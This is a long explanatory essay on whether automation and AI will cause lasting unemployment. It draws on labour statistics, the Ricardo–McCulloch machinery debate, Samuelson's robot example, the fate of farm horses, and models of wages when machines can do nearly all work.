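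Autor, Chin and colleagues later checked this method in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026) by matching individual workers' written answers, from confidential surveys between 2011 and 2023, to the index. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers held job titles introduced since 1970, while the older method gives about one in three. The direct count may be somewhat low, because they required a closer match before classing a job as new. It does not go back to 1940, but it suggests that the 60 per cent estimate is too high.

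Many new titles are also specialities within old work. A children's orthodontist might otherwise have been an ordinary dentist, and people painted nails for money long before the Census Bureau added "Technician, fingernail" to its index in 2000. The figure therefore does not mean that 60 per cent of workers would have had no job without the new titles. It also cannot be compared with the number of titles that fell out of use, because the bureau rarely removes old ones.

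Automation does not seem to create the new titles either. Autor and colleagues used software to compare the text of American patents since 1920 with what each occupation produces and with the tasks its workers do. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, for example, resembles what beauticians sell, while a 1976 patent for processing mail automatically resembles what mail handlers do. New titles appeared more often in occupations with many inventions that improve or extend the product. Inventions that did the workers' tasks reduced employment and did not lead to extra titles.

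Changes in demand also affected how quickly new job titles appeared. They appeared more slowly in occupations hit by competition from Chinese imports, and faster in others where the changing age of the population raised demand, including some low-paid personal services. From 1940 to 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but since 1980 most has been in well-paid professions or, for people without a degree, in low-paid services.

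### Losses counted early and gains counted late

During a transition, statistics can make it look worse than it is. An established firm that dismisses 50 people reports a smaller payroll the next month, but a new firm may start with an unpaid founder and a contractor or two, and report no employees for a year or more. The census index of occupations is even slower to reflect new work, and did not include "Sommelier" until 2010.

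In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) compared job changes at new and existing firms in American records from 1978 to 1998, when computers spread through offices. Firms that first became employers in 1978 or later added 43.13 million jobs over the period, while older firms lost 5.69 million. By 1998 the newer firms had 42.4 per cent of all payroll jobs. A 1978 forecast based only on existing employers would have missed the firms that accounted for the growth.

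Much of this pattern would have appeared without computers. A fixed group of firms loses jobs whenever a member closes, and no new firms can join it, so older firms as a group tend to shrink over any twenty-year period. The totals show how important new firms are to employment, but they do not measure the effect of machines.

Esposito and Zhang therefore compared 84 industries by their exposure, meaning how closely 1980s patents resembled their workers' tasks. The table shows the difference in employment between an industry with average exposure and one with exposure one standard deviation higher, in percentage points of the industry's 1978 employment. The standard errors measure how uncertain each estimate is.

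| | By 1982 | Standard error | By 1998 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing firms | −4.95 | 1.84 | −9.39 | 6.57 |
| New firms | +0.82 | 1.28 | +5.94 | 7.17 |

The early loss at existing firms is fairly clear, but the later gain at new firms is uncertain, with a plausible range from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 20. Esposito and Zhang call the later pattern suggestive but say it does not establish that automation causes losses first and gains a few years later. Some of the patents also came after the job losses they are meant to explain.

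Both are affiliated with micro1, an AI company that may have an interest in the conclusion that new work follows job losses. They take their employment figures from public records that others can check, and they openly report the weakness of the 1998 estimates.

They also simulated how late counting of new work could distort the statistics. In one version of their model, a technology that spreads over seven years reduces paid hours by at most 0.23 per cent, and hours recover after about seven years. If statisticians record the new work one to three years late on average, the measured fall is between 0.6 and 1.0 per cent, and the measured recovery takes up to twelve years. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but payroll statistics do miss some work. They leave out all businesses without employees, and the United States had 30.4 million of these in 2023.

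### Jobs with names and jobs without them

Forecasters rely on the present because their data describe it. In 1986 they could look up the number of typists, but they had no data on how many people would design websites in 2000 and could only have guessed.

In his 1850 pamphlet *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat argued that people misjudge machinery because they notice only its visible effects. He imagined an employer who finds a way to do without one of his two workmen and so saves a franc. The dismissal "is that which is seen", in the English translation on Read Book Online. Onlookers conclude that progress causes misery because they don't consider what happens to the franc. The employer keeps it until competition forces him to lower his price, and then his customers have it. Whoever has the franc will spend it on other work.

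Bastiat opened the pamphlet with the opposite case, a broken window. According to Econlib's *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*, the owner pays six francs for new glass, and people see that the glazier has work. They do not see the shoes or the book the owner would otherwise have bought. In both stories people count only one worker's obvious gain or loss, because someone else's is spread out or never happens.

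Current conditions also affect what people expect. In 1935, when few employers were hiring, the labour economist Ewan Clague wrote that machines seemed likely to go on displacing workers faster than industry could reabsorb them. According to Mokyr and colleagues, he thought age and death would eventually remove the surplus of older workers. He later headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics for nearly twenty years, and unemployment was low for most of that time.

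Even economists have found it easier to imagine existing products made more cheaply than products that do not yet exist. Mokyr and colleagues note that economists writing during the industrial revolution largely overlooked the new industries that inventions would create.

Nobody has shown how much of the error in past forecasts comes from these habits of mind, and some of it has simpler causes. A warning that names a threatened trade is more useful to people in that trade, and to newspapers, than a promise of unspecified jobs. Relying on the present can also make a forecast too optimistic. People who extend current employment figures tend to predict too few job losses, whereas those who focus on the machine tend to predict too many. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, projected existing staffing patterns forward and missed most of the occupational declines between 1988 and 2000.

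### Assuming that new work will arrive in time

Somebody will probably spend the franc, as Bastiat argued, but the dismissed workman may not get any of it. The new job may be in another town, require different skills or come ten years later. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) argues that automation may not cause mass unemployment but may well force workers into disruptive moves to new industries.

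The economy is also not bound to supply new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo reject the idea that every technology raises demand for labour simply because it raises productivity, and they estimate that reinstatement has not kept up with displacement since 1987. In their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues add that even if people always want more goods, demand for labour grows in proportion to productivity only if labour keeps its share of income. In the United States, that share has fallen by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth, since the early 2000s.

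New work appears to depend on where people invest. During the Second World War the American government paid for large factories in some counties but not others. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026) reports that by 1950 the share of workers in new kinds of job was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with factories than in similar ones without. The two groups had not differed in 1940, which suggests that the factories caused the gap. The effect is small, given that 7.2 per cent of all workers were in new work in 1950, but it was about twice as large within manufacturing. Autor says in MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* that creating "a large-scale activity" will create an opportunity for new specialised knowledge.

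People who get new work tend to earn slightly more than similar people in older jobs. Between 2011 and 2023 the difference was nearly 5 per cent for titles introduced since 2000, but it had disappeared for titles from the 1970s, probably because more people had learned the skills. New work also goes disproportionately to the young and the well educated. Autor and colleagues found that workers under 30 were the most likely to have it and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely, both in 1950 and in recent years.

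## Whether the past record is a guide to what AI will do

People who dismiss the fear of AI often argue that it won't cause lasting mass unemployment because earlier machines didn't. Past false alarms are evidence for this view. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader who predicted that within thirty years as little as 2 per cent of the world's labour force could produce all the goods people wanted. Mokyr and colleagues cite this prediction as a reason to be wary of others like it. By 2025, nothing of the kind had happened.

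How much comfort to take from this depends on how many earlier cases there were and how closely AI resembles them.

### A short record

The past record contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. Typists, bookkeeping clerks and bank tellers all lost work mainly to computers, so their histories are closer to one case than to three. There have been perhaps four major waves of new technology: textile machinery and steam, electricity and the petrol engine, post-war automation, and the computer.

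The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for judging such short records. If something has happened *f* times in *n* similar trials, the chance that it happens next time is:

(*f* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

If four waves of automation caused no permanent loss of work, Laplace's rule of succession gives a one in six chance that the next one will. Counting eight episodes instead gives one in ten. The exact figures mean little, because the rule assumes that the episodes are alike, which is the point in dispute. But four or even eight recoveries are too few to show that the risk is negligible.

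AI may also take over more mental work than earlier machines did. Mokyr and colleagues point out that the machines of the industrial revolution replaced strength and dexterity but could not reason, compute, read or hear. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a 2015 blog post replying to their article, argues that this is why people kept finding work. A loom or a steam engine was useless without someone to guide it, so machines that replaced physical work made mental work more valuable. If AI can do the guiding too, workers are less protected. Early computers did some mental work without reducing clerical employment, but they needed a great many people to feed them data and act on the results.

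Some of the recoveries also had help from war, which Woirol noted ended both American debates. Recovery could also be slow. Mokyr and colleagues report that, by many estimates, British wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with the productivity gains of the industrial revolution. A worker could therefore accept the optimistic reading of history and still expect AI to harm the rest of their career.

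### Ricardo's machine

The shortness of the record would matter less if some economic law guaranteed that displaced workers would find other work. David Ricardo once believed in something like such a law. In an 1819 speech to Parliament, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), he denied that machines reduced employers' need for workers. He explained his reasoning the next year in a letter to the Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch, which appears in Ishii's history of their dispute, *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2018). He argued that if a machine put people out of work and wages fell, other employers would find it cheaper to hire people than to buy the machine.

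In 1821 Ricardo changed his mind. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he imagined a man with £20,000 of capital who both farms and manufactures. The man has £7,000 in buildings and tools and uses the other £13,000 to pay his workers. They produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities a year, which covers their wages and leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half the workers build a machine instead.

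| | Before | While they build the machine | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine at the start of the year | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Money for wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The owner is no poorer, because he still has £20,000 of capital and a profit of £2,000, which will buy more if the machine makes goods cheaper. Nobody loses a job while the machine is being built, because building it takes as much labour as the farming it interrupts. But once it is finished, he can employ only 42 workers at the same rate of pay for every 100 he had before, and they produce half as much food.

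Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". He still opposed discouraging machinery, since owners would take their capital abroad. He also expected the harm to shrink with time, because cheaper goods would let the owner save more and hire again. In practice, he thought, inventions came gradually and were mostly funded by new savings rather than money already set aside for wages. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Ricardo seems to take both sides within a single chapter. But Ricardo claimed that a machine could reduce total output and employment, so he could consistently think that most machines would not.

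### Say and McCulloch reply

In *A Treatise on Political Economy*, the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say called it absurd to adopt a machine that reduced output. He pointed to the printing press, which let one printer do the work of 200 copyists. Cheap books sold so well that there were soon more printers than there had been copyists. That required book sales to grow more than two-hundredfold.

Say thought displaced workers could find work even if demand for the same product did not grow that much. In the fourth of his *Letters to Malthus on Political Economy and Stagnation of Commerce* (1821), he imagined a flour mill that replaced twenty men pounding grain by hand. By his figures, the flour cost 6,000 francs instead of 16,000, leaving customers 10,000 francs to spend on something else. One man could run the mill, and the other nineteen were as strong and able as before, so they could make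 whatever people now wanted.

This works if the machine can't also do the next job. A flour mill could not set type or build a bridge, so the nineteen men had plenty of other work they could do. Say briefly considered machines that replaced human labour altogether, and thought that the population need not fall, because there would be as many products as before. He didn't explain how people without wages would get those products.

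McCulloch was dismayed by Ricardo's change of mind and wrote to him in June 1821 that it damaged the reputation of economics. He thought all that mattered was whether a machine made goods cheaper, because everyone gained if it did and nobody would build it if it didn't. Ricardo answered that lower prices were of little use to people who had lost their wages. McCulloch then objected that output could not fall without prices rising. In his own textbook he ridiculed the idea that a manufacturer would be content to make one-eleventh as much cloth as long as his profit stayed the same. He argued that nobody would tie up a fortune in machinery for that when a change of fashion could make it worthless.

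McCulloch was right that Ricardo's owner takes a risk for very little reward, but a small change to the example answers his objection. If £5,500 of wages and the machine produced goods worth £8,000, profit would rise by a quarter to £2,500. The owner would choose the machine for that extra profit, even though output would be little more than half what it had been. McCulloch's statement that machines "never lessen, but always augment gross produce" described the cotton industry well, though he had not proved that it must always hold.

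In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Senior accepted that Ricardo's case was possible but gave it no practical importance. He also showed that the result depends on how the owner pays for the machine. If the owner gives up some luxuries and has the people who made them build the machine instead, the money for other workers' wages doesn't shrink, and the machine later adds to it.

### Samuelson's defence

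Wicksell raised a more technical objection, close to the argument in Ricardo's letter of 1820. Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, reports that Wicksell modernized Ricardo's model and found that new technology raises total output and preserves jobs. However, everyone benefits only if there is a scheme for sharing the profits.

In *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988), the American economist Paul Samuelson replied with an example about robots. Ricardo had assumed that wages stay at the minimum people need to live, because the population grows when wages are above that level and shrinks when they are below it. Samuelson showed that, on this assumption, a profitable invention can reduce both total output and the number of workers.

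A simpler, invented example shows why. An estate grows 120 tons of grain a year. It needs 100 labourers, who each eat one ton, and the owner keeps 20. Robots can grow the same amount on the same land using 90 tons of grain as fuel, so the owner switches to robots and keeps 30. The owner gains 10 tons, the labourers lose 100, and the grain available for people to eat falls from 120 tons to 30. The labourers could win back their jobs by working for less than nine-tenths of a ton each, but they can't live on that.

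Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The robot estate meets this test, since feeding the labourers would mean taking something from the owner. Wicksell thought Pareto optimality ruled out a fall in total output, but Samuelson showed that it doesn't. According to Ishii, Samuelson praised Ricardo's chapter in another paper, from 1989, for undermining a false faith in laissez-faire.

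Samuelson did not accept all of Ricardo's reasoning. Amendola and Gaffard (2009) note in *Revisiting the 'machinery effect'* that Samuelson later called it a fallacy to make the demand for labour depend only on the money set aside for wages. They read Ricardo's example as an account of the difficult years when an economy is changing over to new machines, after which employment recovers.

Populations in rich countries no longer shrink when wages fall below the cost of living. If wages fell that far today, people would more probably depend on relatives or the state. Ricardo's case doesn't make this outcome likely, but it shows that economic principles alone don't make it impossible.

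### What happened to the horses

Ricardo's chapter also describes horses replacing men on a farm, a century before machines replaced the horses. If a farmer with a hundred men could get a larger harvest by giving the food of fifty of them to horses instead, he would do so, and those men would suffer unless the farm's income rose enough to employ them as well.

American farms had fewer than 10 million horses and mules in 1870, about 26 million at the peak in the 1910s, and about 3 million by 1960. Steam power had not reduced their numbers. Railways took over long journeys, but horses still hauled the extra goods that trains carried to and from the stations. Then tractors, lorries and cars took over nearly everything a working horse did. Leontief's imaginary commission of horses, meeting in 1907, would therefore have been badly misled by the past record.

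Equitable Growth compares workers to horses to challenge the usual economic reassurance, which is that lower costs leave customers with more money, and their spending creates demand for the workers a machine has displaced. That argument doesn't depend on the workers being human, so it should have applied to horses too. It failed for them because, by the time machines displaced them, their work was often worth less than their feed and care, much like that of the labourers on the robot estate.

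Unlike horses, which could only pull and carry, people can change tasks. A farm labourer could learn to drive a tractor or work in an office. This is the main reason farm machinery did not leave farm workers permanently idle, but being able to change tasks helps only as long as there are tasks that machines can't do as cheaply as people can.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can also own capital. Someone whose pension is invested in companies that make the machines may grow richer as wages fall. But many people own little or no capital, and Equitable Growth asks what would become of them.

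Voting may be the most important difference, since few of the Luddites had a vote. Voters can tax the owners of machines and use the money for incomes, public services or public jobs. Mokyr and colleagues think lasting mass unemployment is very unlikely, but they still expect that the state may have to top up some wages. However, a vote protects people's incomes more directly than it protects their work, and the owners of machines also influence governments.

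### Why comparative advantage may not pay the rent

Economists have another answer to the horse comparison: comparative advantage, which Simon expected to leave work for people even if machines were better at everything. The principle is sound, but it doesn't set the wage. In an invented example, a machine and a person can each do two kinds of work:

| | Contracts drafted per hour | Calls answered per hour |
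|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

The machine is a hundred times faster than a person at contracts but only ten times faster at calls, so people answer the calls. Suppose machines are scarce and contracts sell for $1 each. A machine can complete 100 contracts an hour, worth $100, so using that hour to answer fifty calls instead would cost $2 a call. A person can answer five calls an hour, so an employer will pay a person up to $10 an hour to do it.

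Now suppose firms build so many machines that an hour of machine time costs only $5. A call answered by machine then costs 10 cents, so nobody will pay a person who answers five calls an hour more than 50 cents an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in calls, but the most she can earn is the cost of getting a machine to do the same work, which has fallen by 95 per cent.

Her 50 cents buys as many contracts and phone calls as her $10 did before, but her rent doesn't fall in the same way, because machines can't produce more land where people want to live and may even compete for it. Grain was the scarce item on the robot estate for the same reason. She probably wouldn't have the job at 50 cents an hour anyway, since hiring and supervising her would cost more than that, and many countries' laws would forbid such a low wage.

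### Models in which machines can do nearly all work

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task people can do. In their model, machines take over increasingly complex tasks. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and wages may rise for ever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages may also fall before then if machines become capable of new tasks faster than firms can build enough machines to do them.

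A much simpler example shows the same pattern. Each unit of a product takes ten hours of work, one hour on each of ten tasks. People can supply 100 hours of labour in total, and an hour of machine time costs one-hundredth of a unit of the product.

| Tasks machines can do | Units produced | Pay per hour, in units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.10 |
| Five | 20 | 0.19 |
| Nine | 100 | 0.91 |
| All ten | as many as the machines allow | 0.01 |

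If machines learn ten tasks one at a time, pay rises about ninefold while people are still needed for at least one task, because their time limits how much anyone can produce. When machines learn the last task, pay drops to the cost of machine time. Someone who watched wages through the first nine steps would have had excellent evidence that pay would keep rising, but that forecast would fail at the tenth.

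The table assumes that firms have as many machines as they need. Suppose instead that there are only 110 hours of machine time. That is enough when five tasks are automated, and pay is 0.19. If machines can then do four more tasks but nobody builds more machines, people still have to do some of the work that machines can do. An hour of human work is then worth no more than an hour of machine time, and pay falls back to 0.10.

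In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo asks what happens in the long run if computing power can do any valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy can't grow without, from supplementary work, which growth doesn't require. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the rest. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

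Many people could still have jobs in such an economy, and those jobs might not be badly paid. If total income rose from $100 to $10,000 while total pay rose from $60 to $80, workers would be better paid but would receive less than 1 per cent of income. If computing became very cheap, their pay could instead fall below what they need to live on. Either way, the owners of the computers would receive nearly all the income, so people's living standards would depend mainly on what they owned and what governments redistributed.

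### Who gets the new tasks

In the past, new tasks for people partly or wholly offset the ones they lost, an effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. Acemoglu and Johnson argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that automation can raise wages only if it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive or with enough extra hiring in related industries. Neither helps much if machines can do the new tasks too.

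How quickly machines learn new tasks matters as much as whether they can learn them. Suppose new tasks equal to 3 per cent of today's work appear every year. If machines take twenty years to learn each one, only people can do the tasks that appeared in the past twenty years, which equal 60 per cent of today's work. If machines take two years, the figure falls to 6 per cent, and a worker who starts three years of training when a task appears would finish a year after machines had learned it.

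### The case that machines will soon take them

Earlier machines did one kind of work, and engineers needed years to design a machine for another. A general AI system could learn a new task much as a person does, and once one copy had learned it, every copy could do it. If AI also did the research that improves AI, it would learn new tasks faster and faster. New occupations might then appear as fast as ever without employing many people.

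Some forecasters think such systems are close. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point at which a company developing general AI would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In a later update, the group reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again and that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident in them.

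If such a system then learned other office work as readily, employers could soon have machines that do most office tasks, including new ones, and the past two centuries would be a poor guide to what follows. But the group's original model based its dates on the evaluator METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, and skill at coding may not carry over to work whose results are harder to check. The dates also shifted by more than a year within three months, which shows how uncertain they are. Even an accurate forecast of what AI will be able to do would not be enough to forecast jobs. Employment figures from 2026 can't show whether the past is a good guide, because employers don't yet have these systems.

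### The case that people will keep enough work

Machines may be able to do nearly every task and still leave people a few that matter. In the ten-task example, people were best paid when only one task remained. If that task is essential and customers want much more of the product, it could employ a great many people at high wages.

Some of this work may exist because customers want a human to do it. Computers have played better chess than the world champion since the 1990s, and people still pay to watch humans play. Patients may want a nurse who knows what pain is like, and parents may want a teacher who cares about their child. A better machine doesn't satisfy these wishes, and people who spend less on manufactured goods and software will have more to spend on human service. Demand for human workers could still shrink, as it did for horses. Americans keep several million horses, mostly for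 riding and sport, but far fewer than when they needed horses for work. Human service also needs customers with money, so it can't easily support everyone if most income goes to a few owners.

Physical work should change more slowly than office work. A company can copy software in seconds, but it has to manufacture, power and repair every robot. Mokyr and colleagues observed that jobs requiring fine control of movement and constant adjustment to new surroundings were among the hardest to automate. Robots are improving, but even if one could do everything a plumber does, plumbers would still have work until factories had made enough of these robots at a low enough price.

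Firms are also slow to reorganise around a machine that works. Say noted that a new cloth-shearing machine cost 25,000 to 30,000 francs, and that many manufacturers waited for others to prove its worth. He thought this delay prevented nearly all the harm, but what happened to the hand spinners shows that he overstated its benefit. Delay only postpones the losses, though a slow decline does hurt fewer people than a fast one. AI may spread faster than earlier machines, since many firms already have the computers and can rent the software by the month.

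The law could preserve work for much longer. Governments already require a qualified person to prescribe drugs or judge a criminal case, and voters could extend such rules to other jobs even if machines could do them. Customers would then pay higher prices. Ricardo warned that a country which discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad, which is a serious objection to protecting jobs in manufacturing or software. The objection is weaker for nurses, teachers and judges, who have to work where their patients, pupils and defendants are.
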